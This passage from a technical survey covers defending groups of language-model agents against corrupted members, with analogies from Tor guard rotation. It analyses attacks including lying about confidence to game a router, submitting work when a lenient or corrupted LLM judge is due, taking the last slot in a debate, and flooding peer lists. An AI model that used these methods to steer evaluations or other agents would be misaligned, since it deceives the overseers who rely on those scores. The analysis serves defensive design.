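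This is a worst case. Several agents may write equally good answers and approve one another's. Luo and colleagues also designed the weights to reduce the influence of untrustworthy voters. Lowering the quorum to four would also help, but two quorums of four can overlap in a single Byzantine agent, which could vote for two conflicting answers.

### Agreement without a leader

Jo proposes DecentLLMs, a system that has no leader to rotate. Several worker agents answer the question at the same time, and evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The evaluators exchange scores and combine them for each answer by computing the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

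DecentLLMs answered 71% of 100 questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Leader-based systems scored 64% when the leader's proposal needed two thirds of the votes and 50% when it needed a simple majority. Both baselines were simulated with a leader that always proposed the worst answer that could still pass. Real leaders would often propose something better, so the actual advantage of DecentLLMs is probably smaller.

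The comparison of delays is similarly biased. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were Byzantine, while the delay of the leader-based systems grew almost in proportion to the number of Byzantine agents. But Jo assumed that all the Byzantine agents led one after another. In a group of seven with two Byzantine agents, a random draw makes the first two leaders Byzantine only 8% of the time.

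DecentLLMs still depends on its evaluators. In one test, Jo combined eight honest evaluators with Byzantine ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. The system chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators but chose the bad one with seven, even though they were still a minority of the 15. The bad answers in these experiments were also easy to recognize because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. Jo acknowledges that the geometric median becomes vulnerable when honest evaluators disagree widely, as they might about a plausible wrong answer.

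Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) repeat this criticism in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. They call the scoring filter in DecentLLMs brittle when scores vary a lot, and add that every evaluator has to be connected to every worker. They did not test DecentLLMs, so their criticism is based on its design rather than a measured failure.

In the paper's own method, each agent scores its neighbors' answers, ignores some of those it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The paper compares this with an older method that trusts each agent's self-reported confidence. The test group had four strong agents, two weak ones and an attacker that always reported full confidence. On math problems with every agent connected, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50% under the older method and to 78% under the new one.

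Removing the leader does not stop attackers from stalling a group. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked language-model agents to settle on a number by sending messages to everyone, with no leader. Even with no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of runs reached valid agreement. Adding Byzantine agents made agreement rarer, mostly because the group ran out of time and seldom because it settled on a bad value. The experiments used two fairly small models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, and the larger one did much better (67.4% against 15.8%). DecentLLMs avoids this particular problem because its evaluators calculate the result from their scores instead of talking until they agree.

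### The order of agents in a debate

An agent can also have extra influence because of where its message appears. The order in which a language model reads other agents' arguments can affect its conclusion.

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed order with a random one in debates where every agent reads every other agent's argument. It found no significant difference in accuracy over 20 repetitions. One would expect this if nobody knows in advance which agents are right, because a fixed order is just one of the orders a random draw could produce.

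The order of the agents made a large difference when the researchers put those with the correct answer last. This raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 41.2% to 64.0% on logic puzzles, and that of a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 from 65.2% to 89.6% on questions about geometric shapes. Some stronger models gained less, such as GPT-4o mini, which improved by three to four points on these two tasks. Real groups can't use this method because it requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

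Late positions help wrong answers too. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with 40 agents on one side of a question and added agents with the opposite view after them. About 20 late agents were enough to change the outcome half the time.

An attacker would therefore want to speak last. In a group of ten with a fixed order, an attacker who can choose which agent to compromise can speak last in every debate. If the group draws a new order each time and the attacker has to choose before the draw, the compromised agent speaks last in one debate out of ten on average. The experiments did not include an attacker, but they suggest that random order has little effect on average accuracy, though the agents agreed with each other somewhat less than under a fixed order.

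Zhang and colleagues also propose ordering agents by how much others agree with them, as a practical way to put good answers last. This raised accuracy in most of their tests, by as much as 9.6 points. But a group of attackers could get one of their own into the last position by all giving the same wrong answer.

### Cycling through judges

Developers often use language models as judges to score other models' answers. Some judges are consistently strict and others lenient, so the score depends partly on which judge gives it. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) prove in *CyclicJudge* that using judges in turn gives a more precise average score than choosing one at random each time.

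Their proof starts by splitting each score into parts. When judge $\ell$ scores a model's $j$-th answer to question $i$, the score is

$$X_{ij\ell} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_{ij} + \gamma_\ell + \varepsilon_{ij\ell}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's true ability, $\alpha_i$ reflects how easy the question is for that model, and $\beta_{ij}$ covers differences between its answers to the same question. $\gamma_\ell$ is the judge's bias, and $\varepsilon_{ij\ell}$ is everything else. Using more questions or answers reduces the random parts, but not the bias of a single fixed judge.

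Suppose there are $n$ questions, $K$ judges and enough money for $B$ scores per question. The developer could have all the judges score each answer, or use more answers and have one judge score each, chosen either at random or in a cycle. Leaving aside the variation between questions, which is the same in every case, the variances of the average score are

$$V_{\text{all}} = \frac{K\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB}$$

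$$V_{\text{random}} = \frac{\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB}$$

$$V_{\text{cycle}} = \frac{\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nB}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the matching part of the score. Subtracting the third formula from the second leaves $\sigma_\gamma^2/nB$, which cannot be negative, so the cycle is never worse than a random choice. A random choice might use a strict judge three times out of five and never use a lenient one. When $B$ is a multiple of $K$, a cycle uses each judge equally often, so their biases cancel. The cycle is also never worse than using all the judges on each answer, because it uses the same budget to cover a wider variety of answers.

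Zhu and colleagues checked this with 12,000 scores that five judges gave three models on MT-Bench, a conversation test. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the numerator of the formula is about 1.75 for the cycle, 2.70 for random choice and 2.82 for all judges. With five scores per question, switching from random choice to a cycle reduced the variance by about 30% to 35% across the three models.

The model defines bias relative to the average of the judges, so the biases cancel by definition. If all five judges score long answers too high, the cycle does not correct that error. It also corrects only the average over many answers, because each answer still gets its score from one judge, who may be strict or lenient.

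### Timing a submission for a lenient judge

The proof concerns honest judges and does not include an attacker. A fixed cycle could help an attacker that chooses when to submit work. If five judges take turns and the attacker knows whose turn is next, it can wait for the judge it prefers. If nobody else is submitting, it can also send up to four throwaway submissions to reach that judge.

In data from Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7.13 on average across the five judges, but 8.39 when Llama 3.3 70B was the judge. A developer who could have Llama score every answer would gain about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, while competing models often differ by less than half a point. An attacker who knows which model will read its work can also write instructions designed to fool that model.

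The risk is greater if one of the five judges is corrupted and each judge can approve a submission alone. If the judges rotate in a known cycle, the attacker can wait for that judge's turn and succeed on the first real attempt. If the judge is drawn at random, each attempt has a one in five chance of success, but an attacker who can resubmit freely has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Random assignment therefore needs a limit on resubmissions, or a rule that sends a revised submission back to the judge who rejected it.

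The group can make the cycle less predictable and keep its balance by shuffling the five judges for each block of five answers. Every judge still scores one answer per block, so the biases cancel as before. But an attacker who sees the first four judges of a block knows who the fifth will be. It is safer to collect all five submissions first and then assign the judges at random. An attacker with one submission in the batch then has a one in five chance of getting the judge it wants, whenever it submits. However, early submissions have to wait for the batch to fill.

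### Combining the judges' scores

Using several judges on the same answer makes timing less useful, but an attacker who controls one judge may still control the result. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, study panels that average their members' scores. If the honest judges on a panel of $N$ give an answer $y$ on average and one corrupted judge gives it $c$, the corrupted judge shifts the panel's average by

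$$\frac{c-y}{N}$$

Adding judges makes $N$ larger, but the attacker can make $c$ larger too. Acharya and colleagues prove that one corrupted judge can therefore shift the average without limit, however large the panel is. For example, if four honest judges give 6.8, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2 and a corrupted one gives 1,000, the average is about 206, while the median is 7.1.

The result requires scores outside the permitted scale, and simple software can reject such scores. A ten-point scale limits the damage, but it can still be serious. If four honest judges give Qwen 2.5 7B its average of 7.13 and the fifth always gives 10, the panel's average rises by 0.57, which is more than the gap between many competing models. Rotating the judges and averaging their scores does not help, because the corrupted judge still supplies a fifth of the scores.

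Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median, which DecentLLMs also uses. The geometric median takes all the criteria into account together, so it can give less weight to a judge whose individual scores seem plausible but whose combination of scores is far from the other judges'. With a panel of three, it can withstand one corrupted judge but not two.

The researchers replaced some of the judges' scores with bad ones. When 40% of scores on one benchmark were corrupted and could fall far outside the scale, the panel's typical error was about 4,951 with the average and 9.2 with the geometric median. The comparison is more realistic when the corrupted scores stay within the scale. With 30% of scores corrupted this way, the geometric median reduced one panel's error from about 1.45 to 1.18. When no scores were corrupted, it increased the error by at most 6.4%.

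A group could combine this protection with a cycle by averaging each judge's scores over its turns and then taking the median of those averages. One corrupted judge out of five could then move the result only within the range of the honest judges' averages. The honest judges' biases would no longer cancel exactly, because the median keeps whatever bias the middle judge has. This method also works only for an overall score based on many answers, so if a single submission could do serious harm, several judges need to score it.

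## Reshuffling communication partners

Agents can also work without a leader or judge by reading one another's answers and voting. An attacker's influence then depends on which agents read its messages, so the group can try to limit that influence by changing the links between agents.

Tests of reshuffling on language models have mostly measured whether it harms accuracy when nobody attacks. The best tests with attackers were done on groups of computers that train a shared model.

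### Two new peers every round

The simplest version is Random-NoDup, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* Eight agents running the same model first answer a question alone. In each later round, every agent draws two different peers at random, reads their latest answers and updates its own. An agent may draw the same peer in more than one round. A full debate lasts 14 rounds, and the group's answer is the one most agents give.

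The researchers compared this with a fixed ring, in which each agent always reads the same two neighbors. They also tried a version that keeps one neighbor and redraws the other, and a method that learns from practice questions which links are useful. The table shows average results for GPT-4o mini on five sets of questions.

| Method | Rounds | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring | 14 | 76.27% | 57,250 |
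| One fixed and one random peer | 14 | 77.07% | 57,520 |
| Learned links | 14 | 76.27% | 57,590 |
| Random-NoDup | 14 | 76.87% | 57,380 |
| Random-NoDup, stopped early | 3 | 77.33% | 12,360 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the methods. Random peers beat the ring by 0.6 points, but scores on a single set of questions often varied by one to three points between runs. The three-round version scored 43.3% on a set of hard science questions in one group of runs and 48.7% in another.

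The 78% saving in tokens comes from stopping early. Wang and colleagues did not test a ring that stops after three rounds, but it would probably save about as much, because its agents also read two messages per round.

The results were similar with three other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, the ring never had a detectable advantage over random peers. Stopping early sometimes reduced accuracy, though, as when it lowered GPT-4.1's score on school math problems from 96.0% to 91.3%.

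None of these experiments included an attacker, but a simple calculation shows how the draw would limit one. Suppose two of the eight agents are corrupted. In a ring, an attacker who can choose their positions puts one on each side of a victim, which then reads only corrupted answers in all 13 updates. Under Random-NoDup, an honest agent draws both corrupted peers in one update out of 21 on average.

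However, six honest agents make 78 draws in a full debate, so there is a 98% chance that at least one of them draws both corrupted peers at some point. The three-round version has only 12 draws, which lowers the chance to 44%. Stopping early therefore gives the attacker fewer opportunities and also saves computation. Random pairing also brings more honest agents into contact with the attacker over time.

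### Moving agents around a fixed graph

A group of agents can also keep its communication graph fixed and change which agent occupies each position. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *PEAR*, a debate method for five agents.

1. Each agent answers the question alone and rates its confidence from 1 to 5.
2. A central program, the router, starts with a fixed graph of roles in which every role receives critiques from two others. It considers many ways of assigning the agents to these roles and scores each one.
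3. The router draws one assignment at random, favoring those with higher scores.
4. Agents send critiques along the resulting links. Each recipient accepts or rejects every critique it gets, then revises its answer and its confidence.
5. The router updates each agent's influence, a number between 0 and 1. The new value is the average of the old one and the share of the agent's latest critiques that recipients accepted.

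Steps 2 to 5 repeat for five rounds, and a majority vote decides the answer. The router scores an assignment with three terms:

$$S = 0.4\,T - 0.7\,I - 0.7\,L$$

$T$ is the share of links that run from a confident agent (4 or 5) to an unsure one (3 or lower) with a different answer. $I$ is the sender's influence averaged over all links, so an assignment scores lower if it gives more recipients to agents that have already persuaded many others. $L$ penalizes senders that rate their own confidence at 1 or 2.

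Feng and colleagues compared PEAR with fixed graphs and with a random baseline, in which each agent receives critiques from randomly chosen peers in every round. The table shows the paper's detailed results averaged over six models and four sets of questions.

| Links | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Star | 67.4% |
| Ring | 67.9% |
| Chain | 68.1% |
| Complete graph | 69.0% |
| Random peers | 69.0% |
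| PEAR | 74.8% |

The text of the paper gives averages, such as 70.1% for PEAR and 62.0% for the complete graph, that do not match its detailed results. The figures here come from the detailed results and agree with another passage in the paper, where PEAR's advantage over random peers is 5.7 points.

Random peers did as well as the complete graph while using roughly 12% fewer tokens. PEAR used about as many tokens as the random baseline, so its extra accuracy comes from choosing the links well, not from reshuffling alone. Its lead may be smaller than the table suggests. In tests of two of the models on the full versions of two question sets, PEAR beat the best fixed graph by 0.8 to 3.9 points.

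PEAR's experiments also have no deliberate attacker. Together with the Random-NoDup results, they show that a group can reshuffle its links without losing accuracy, but not that reshuffling stops attacks. Random links may be worse than well-chosen ones under attack. *TodyComm* (2026), a method that learns to route messages around unreliable agents, became less accurate at every attack rate when it built its links in random order.

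### How an attacker could exploit the router

PEAR relies on agents to report their own confidence honestly. An attacker can always report 5, which avoids the penalty for low confidence and makes the router more likely to send the attacker's critiques to unsure agents that disagree with it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge self-reported confidence as a limitation, but they discuss poor calibration, not lying.

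The influence penalty should eventually work against such an attacker. With ten links in the graph, each link from the attacker to an unsure agent with a different answer adds 0.04 to the score, while the penalty subtracts 0.07 times the attacker's influence, so the penalty exceeds the reward once influence is above 0.57. An attacker whose critiques are all accepted has an influence of 0.5 after one round and 0.75 after two, so the router would still favor its links in the first two rounds of a five-round debate.

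The penalty can limit an attacker's reach only if some roles have more recipients than others. If every role sends critiques to two agents, every assignment has the same penalty. Feng and colleagues specify how many critiques each role receives, but not how many it sends. In their worked example, one agent sends critiques to all four others in the first round, and every agent sends critiques to two others in each of the next two rounds, so the graphs cannot all come from moving agents around one fixed graph.

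The penalty does seem to have affected the experiments. Removing it lowered average accuracy on three models from 65.7% to 60.3%. But the 65.7% figure also conflicts with the detailed results, which average 69.5% for the same models.

The paper's measure of how evenly influence is spread is of little use for judging the threat from an attacker at the hub. A star scores 0.961 out of 1, almost the same as PEAR's 0.979, even though the star's hub reaches every other agent. The measure uses the share of an agent's critiques that recipients accept, so a hub that persuades two of its four recipients counts the same as an agent that persuades one of two.

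Peer-to-peer networks can move members around a fixed graph without a router. In *PEERSWAP* (Guerraoui, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2024), two linked peers swap places at random times by exchanging their entire lists of neighbors, which leaves the graph's shape unchanged. Guerraoui and colleagues prove an upper bound on the time before each peer's neighbors are close to a uniform random sample. In well-connected networks, this time grows very slowly with the number of peers.

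Until then, an attacker who knows the starting positions can partly predict who will be linked to whom. The proof also assumes that no peer fails, so it does not cover peers that lie about their neighbors during a swap. A small group of agents can avoid the wait by having a program reassign all the positions, but that program becomes a central target.

### Random peers with attackers present

An agent needs to read more than two peers to protect itself against one that lies, because with only two it has little to compare. For example, the method of Lee and colleagues ignores some of the neighbors an agent rates poorly. If it is set to ignore up to two neighbors and an agent has only two, the agent may have nothing left to read.

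*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) studies how many random peers are enough. Its method, robust pull-based epidemic learning (RPEL), trains a shared model across computers, called nodes, without a central server. Each node has its own data and copy of the model. In every round, an honest node does the following:

1. It improves its copy of the model slightly using its own data.
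2. It draws $s$ other nodes at random and requests their copies.
3. It combines these with its own copy using a robust average, which limits the effect of extreme values.

A robust average can discard the highest and lowest values of each model parameter before averaging the rest. This works as long as attackers supply fewer than half of the model copies. The attackers in this study know everything the honest nodes send and can send a different corrupted copy to each node that asks.

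### The effective adversarial fraction

The average draw is not the main concern, because one very unlucky draw can corrupt an honest node, which may then pass on the damage. El Mrini and colleagues therefore look for a number $\hat b$ that is very likely to be the most attackers any honest node draws in any round. Counting the node's own copy, the effective adversarial fraction is

$$\frac{\hat b}{s+1}$$

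Suppose there are $n$ nodes, $b$ of which are attackers, and training lasts $T$ rounds. The number of attackers $X$ in one draw follows the hypergeometric distribution introduced earlier for committees, with a draw of $s$ from the other $n-1$ nodes. Since $n-b$ honest nodes each make $T$ draws, the chance that any draw contains more than $\hat b$ attackers is at most

$$T\,(n-b)\,P(X > \hat b)$$

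One of the paper's experiments has 100 nodes, ten of them attackers, and each honest node draws 15 peers in each of 200 rounds. An average draw contains 1.5 attackers, which is 9% of the 16 copies a node combines. But the 90 honest nodes make 18,000 draws. A single draw contains eight or more attackers about 1.5 times in a million, so the chance of this happening during training is about 2.6%. The bound on attackers per draw is therefore $\hat b = 7$, and the effective adversarial fraction is 7/16, or 0.44.

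This is more than four times the attackers' share of the network and not far below one half. El Mrini and colleagues report that with more than ten attackers, the fraction exceeds one half and robust averaging fails. A group that based its defenses on the average draw would badly underestimate how many peers it needs.

Larger networks need few extra peers. In simulations of 100,000 nodes with 10% attackers, 30 random peers were enough to give every honest node an honest majority in all 200 rounds. By direct calculation, the chance that at least one of the 18 million draws lacks an honest majority is about 6%. If the links were fixed and the attacker could choose its positions, a node would need 20,000 neighbors to be certain of an honest majority.

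### What the experiments found

In the experiment with 100 nodes, RPEL reached very high accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits under three kinds of attack. It did equally well with 30 nodes, six of them attackers. A harder test, classifying small photographs, used 20 nodes, including three attackers. When each node drew six peers, accuracy was almost 75%, about the same as when each node used copies from all 19 others.

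Only the first of these experiments needed random draws to keep attackers in the minority. In the 30-node test, each node combined 16 copies and there were six attackers, so even a node that drew all six would have an honest majority. The 20-node test also ensured an honest majority, because its three attackers could supply at most three of seven copies.

El Mrini and colleagues also compared RPEL with methods that use a fixed graph with the same number of links. RPEL was more robust, especially when there were few links, and its worst-performing honest node did better than the worst under the other methods. The comparison placed the attackers at random, which helped the fixed-graph methods. If attackers can choose their positions, a fixed-graph method has to be set up to tolerate all of them surrounding the same node, which greatly reduces its accuracy.

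The set of attackers may change between rounds, as long as it never exceeds $b$ nodes and does not depend on the next draw. If an adaptive attacker could see the draw and compromise nodes before they replied, it could corrupt ten of a victim's 15 peers in a single round.

These results are hard to apply to small groups of language models, partly because of the groups' size. If two of eight agents are corrupted, an agent that reads four peers and counts its own answer always has an honest majority, whether its peers are random or fixed. An agent that reads only two random peers will sometimes have a corrupted majority, so in a group this small, reshuffling cannot give the guarantee that reading more peers does.

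The other is that RPEL combines numbers, while agents usually exchange arguments. Software can discard the highest and lowest numbers in a set, but it has no equally simple way to average five explanations. The calculation of how often an agent meets a corrupted majority therefore still applies to language models, but the proof that robust averaging then limits the damage does not.

### Why pulling is safer than accepting pushes

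RPEL nodes use only the copies they request. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) explains the difference between push and pull protocols using the spread of a rumor. In a push protocol, members who know the rumor send it to random neighbors. In a pull protocol, members who don't know the rumor ask random neighbors for it. A push-pull protocol does both.

Push and pull protocols can expose nodes to about the same mix of messages if every node follows the rules. But an attacker that ignores the rules can send its message to every honest node in every round under a push protocol, while under a pull protocol it has to wait until a node asks.

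In the example with 100 nodes, suppose each honest node pushes its copy to 15 others, while each of the ten attackers pushes to everyone. An honest node then receives about 13.5 honest copies and ten corrupted ones. When it combines these with its own copy, 41% of the copies are corrupted, compared with 9% on average if it pulls from 15 random peers. The attackers could raise their share further by sending several copies each, unless the receivers checked for duplicates.

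For language-model agents, a shared channel where anyone can post works like a push protocol, because one agent can fill it with messages that all the others read. The software around each agent could instead pick its peers at random and discard any message the agent did not request. This would not protect an agent whose requests pass through a compromised router, which could replace the replies.

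### Finding random peers when attackers flood the lists

RPEL assumes that every node can draw uniformly from a complete list of nodes. In a large open network, no node has such a list. Each node keeps a short list of others, called its view, and updates it by exchanging names with them. This is called peer sampling, and attackers can exploit it by spreading their own names as widely as possible.

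In *AUPE* (2026), Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère describe how the problem reinforces itself. Attackers push their own names to honest nodes and, when asked for their views, return only the names of other attackers. Honest nodes store some of these names and pass them on. The more attackers a node has in its view, the more often it contacts them, and it may eventually be cut off from honest nodes entirely.

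To defend against this, Brahms, an influential design from 2008, limits how fast nodes can push their names, for instance by requiring them to solve a small computational puzzle for each message. A node that receives more pushes than expected does not update its view in that round. Each new view also combines names from pushes and pulls in fixed proportions, so that neither source can fill the view alone.

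The fourth defense is a history sample, which makes up part of every view. For each place in the sample, a node has a function that turns any name into a random-looking number, and the node keeps the name with the lowest number so far. Repeating a name does not change its number, so flooding gives an attacker no advantage in the sample once the node has seen enough honest names.

The rest of the view has no such protection. Mukam and colleagues simulated 10,000 nodes, each with a view of 160 names, a third of which came from the history sample. When attackers controlled 26% of the nodes, those nodes made up 77% of the average honest node's view.

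*BASALT* (2021) applies the history sample's method to the entire view and regularly replaces some of the functions so that the view keeps changing. The paper reports that attackers' share of the samples is very close to their share of the network. In simulations by Mukam and colleagues, however, attackers filled more than 90% of BASALT's views once they controlled over 24% of the nodes.

AUPE adds a count of how often each name has arrived. A frequent name is less likely to enter the memory from which a node fills the unprotected part of its view:

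$$P(\text{enter}) = \frac{\text{count of the rarest name}}{\text{count of this name}}$$

If the rarest name has arrived five times and an attacker's name 50 times, the attacker's name enters with probability 0.1. When attackers made up 26% of the network, this method lowered their share of views from 77% to 46%, still almost twice their real share. Results improved when some nodes ran on secure hardware and pooled their counts. When attackers made up 30% of the network, making 10% of nodes trusted in this way cut the attackers' share of views by 20% compared with Brahms.

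### Attackers that wait before flooding

*Hopper* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère, 2026) demonstrates that counting how often each name has arrived since the start creates a new weakness. Attackers can behave normally until every name has a high count, then start flooding. Suppose each name has arrived 10,000 times, and attackers then spread their names ten times as often as honest ones. After each honest name has arrived another 100 times, its count is 10,100, while an attacker's name has a count of 11,000. AUPE would treat the attacker's name as only 9% more common, although it has recently been arriving ten times as often.

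In a simulation of 1,000 nodes, the 20% that were attackers waited 10,000 rounds before flooding. Their share of AUPE's views jumped from 20% to about 68% and stayed above 20% for the remaining 10,000 rounds. Rounds in such networks often last minutes, so draws could be badly biased for a week or more.

Hopper stores approximate counts in a small fixed memory and halves them all when it runs out of room, so recent behavior soon outweighs old behavior. Views settled within a few hundred rounds of the attack. The table shows the share of an average honest node's view that attackers held at that point.

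| Attackers in the network | Attackers in Hopper's views |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 40% | 70% |

Hopper therefore works well against a small minority of attackers but poorly against a large one. It can also use trusted nodes that pool their counts, but attackers can recognize these nodes more easily because their views are cleaner. When 30% of the nodes were trusted, an attacker who could read every honest node's view found about three quarters of the trusted nodes, although a third of its guesses were wrong.

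Even a modest bias in the lists matters when nodes make many draws. In the earlier example, with ten attackers among 100 nodes, the expected number of draws with eight or more attackers was 0.03 over all of training. If flooding gave attackers 20 of the 99 names on each honest node's list instead of ten, the expected number would rise to about 35.

A company that runs all its own agents can avoid this problem by drawing communication partners from a complete list of those agents. An open marketplace has no such list, so it would need a way to stop real members from advertising themselves too often. It would also need the limit on fake identities that Brahms and its successors assume.

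## How rotation exposes more agents to an attacker already inside

Rotating partners keeps an attacker from surrounding any one agent for long, but it also brings the attacker into contact with more of the group. When one contact is enough to do harm, agents may be safer keeping the same partners.

### One contact or several

Suppose a fraction $f$ of an agent's possible partners are corrupted, and the agent draws a new partner every round. After $k$ independent draws, the chance that it has met at least one corrupted partner is

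$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If a tenth of the partners are corrupted and an agent draws a new partner at random each round, it has about an 88% chance of meeting at least one corrupted partner within 20 rounds. If every agent instead draws one partner and keeps it, 90% of agents never meet a corrupted partner, and the other 10% meet one every round.

In both cases, the average agent spends two of the 20 rounds with a corrupted partner. Rotation spreads the same amount of contact over more agents, so the damage depends on how many contacts an attack needs. The table shows the share of agents harmed after 20 rounds.

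| Contacts needed | New partner every round | Same partner throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 10% |
| 4 | 13% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 10% |

A single contact may be enough to steal a password or plant an instruction in an agent's memory, and rotation helps such attacks reach most of the group. Changing an agent's opinion may take several rounds of argument, which rotation can interrupt. The figures in the table apply if contacts with different corrupted partners have a cumulative effect on an agent. If one attacker needs several rounds in a row with its victim, rotation protects the group better than the figures show.

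Changing partners occasionally can be riskier than changing every round or never changing. The risk is highest when each partnership lasts just long enough for an attack to succeed. Suppose an attack needs five contacts and each partnership lasts five rounds. An agent then has four partners in 20 rounds, and there is a 34% chance that at least one of them is corrupted and the attack succeeds. That chance is 4% with a new partner every round and 10% with the same partner throughout.

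Lasting partnerships also protect separate secrets better than a shared one. If 20 honest agents all know the same password and each draws one lasting partner, there is an 88% chance that at least one of those partners is corrupted, so the attacker will probably learn the password in the first round. Lasting partnerships help more when a group votes, because only 10% of the agents have a corrupted partner and the majority can outvote them. Under rotation, 88% of the agents meet a corrupted partner, which is too many to outvote.

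### Why Tor users keep the same entry relay

The designers of the anonymity network Tor faced the same choice. A Tor user's traffic passes through a circuit of three volunteer-run relays. The entry relay's operator can see who the user is, and the exit relay's operator can see which site the user visits. An attacker who runs both relays can link the user to the site by matching the timing of the traffic.

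When Tor launched in 2003, the client (the software users run) picked relays uniformly at random, according to *Changing of the Guards* (Elahi, Bauer and colleagues, 2012). The Tor Project's *Tor Guard Specification* explains why drawing new relays for every circuit fails in the long run. An attacker that runs a fraction $f$ of the network controls both ends of a fraction $F=f^2$ of circuits, so its chance of seeing at least one of a user's $C$ circuits is $1-(1-F)^C$. An attacker that runs a tenth of the network has a 63% chance after 100 circuits and a 99% chance after 500. Clients switched circuits about every ten minutes, so 100 circuits lasted less than 17 hours.

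Tor therefore introduced entry guards. Each client chose three relays and entered the network only through them. If all three are honest, the attacker cannot link the user to any site. If one is hostile, an attacker with a tenth of the network controls both ends of about 3.3% of that user's circuits, compared with 1% without guards. Elahi and colleagues cite earlier analysis that found this preferable to a small, constant risk for every user.

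*Better guard rotation parameters* (Dingledine, 2011) describes another benefit of guards. Without them, an attacker can break every circuit it cannot exploit, and the client will keep building new ones until the attacker controls both ends of one. Agents that immediately replace any unresponsive partner would give an attacker a similar opportunity.

Clients still replaced each guard after 30 to 60 days, mainly so that old relays would not accumulate too many users. To measure the added risk, Elahi and colleagues simulated 80,000 clients using records of real relays from April to November 2011. With scheduled replacement, each client used an average of 19 guards. Without it, clients added a guard only when too many of theirs were offline, and they used an average of five.

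Elahi and colleagues also added one fast, hostile guard an hour after all clients had chosen honest ones. *One Fast Guard for Life (or 9 months)* summarizes the results and reports that 14% of clients used the hostile guard within three months under the replacement schedule, compared with only 10% by the end of eight months without it. But under the schedule, the share of clients with the hostile guard leveled off, because some clients dropped it as others picked it up, while the share without the schedule kept rising. They therefore did not recommend abolishing rotation until there was a suitable alternative.

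Larger attackers were much more likely to succeed. Dingledine and colleagues cite a finding that an attacker with 13.8% of the network had a 90% chance of becoming a given client's guard within eight months. Elahi and colleagues estimated that a client went through about 17 guards in that time, and the exposure formula then gives nearly the same probability, $1-(1-0.138)^{17}$, or about 0.92. Dingledine and colleagues also cite a study in which an attacker with a tenth of the guard capacity and a fast exit relay had an 80% chance of compromising at least one circuit of any given user within six months.

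In 2014, Dingledine and colleagues proposed that each client use a single guard and keep it for nine months. An attacker with a tenth of the guard capacity would have a 10% chance of being a client's only guard, compared with a 27% chance of being one of three. They also wanted to admit only faster relays as guards, so that no user would be stuck with a slow connection. This would remove about 7% of guard capacity and raise the attacker's share from 10% to 10.7%.

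A planned term is only an upper limit, because partners can disappear before it ends. In the network's records, a guard chosen by a client was still available six or nine months later only 40% to 50% of the time. Guards that did not last nine months typically first dropped out after about 40 days.

Dingledine and colleagues also explain that rotation protects users who develop new habits or whose old profile loses its value to the attacker. If a user's habits stay the same, one period with a hostile guard can reveal them, and switching guards afterward does not undo the harm. Similarly, an agent that gets a new password for each task has more to gain from changing partners than one that keeps the same password for months.

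### Tor's current settings

Tor adopted only part of the plan. It moved to one guard in 2014, but the Tor Project's current specification suggests a guard lifetime of 120 days, with a minimum of 60 days for a guard the client has confirmed. The specification describes all its suggested values as arbitrary. The formal proposal, Kadianakis and Hopper's *The move to a single guard node* (2014), notes that nobody had yet analyzed the effect of the longer guard lifetime.

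Keeping a guard for four months can also leave a client with an unsuitable one. *RPKI-Based Location-Unaware Tor Guard Relay Selection Algorithms*, a 2025 paper on choosing safer guards, notes that a client keeps its guard even if the user moves to a place where the guard no longer offers the intended protection.

Tor clients had trouble keeping to a single guard. Perry (2018) explains in *The move to two guard nodes* that Tor does not allow the same relay, or two closely related relays, in one circuit. When a client's only guard conflicted with another relay, the client used a backup guard for that circuit. An attacker could force this to happen and then watch for the extra connection. Perry argued that clients should use two guards all the time, although an attacker would then become one of them about twice as fast. An attacker with a tenth of the network would have an even chance of becoming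 a client's guard after four rotations (about 14 months) if the client used two guards, compared with seven rotations (about two years) if it used one.

The specification's default is still one guard, but in June 2022 clients on the live network were set to use two. In *We're trying out guard-n-primary-guards-to-use=2*, Tor's developers said they hoped this would relieve overloaded relays.

Even removing bad relays forces honest users to choose new ones. *Sociotechnical Aspects of Tor Relay Rejection* (2026) simulates four recent cases in which Tor excluded groups of relays. When users replaced a lost guard, their connection to the new one could pass through a suspicious network operator that their old connection had avoided. Expelling a suspected agent would likewise give all its former partners new partners from a pool that might contain other attackers.

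### Slow and fast rotation together

A long-serving guard can become a target. Tor's onion services are websites and other services that hide their location. Anyone can make an onion service build new circuits, so an attacker can repeat the request until one of the attacker's own relays is next to the service's guard. The attacker then knows which relay to break into, or whose operator to pressure. The Tor Project's *Tor Vanguards Specification* calls this a guard discovery attack.

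The defense also limits the choice of later relays in the circuit. In the Tor Project's *Full Vanguards*, an optional mode for long-running services, a service chooses four relays for the second position and six for the third. It replaces the two sets at different rates because an attacker can target them in two ways.

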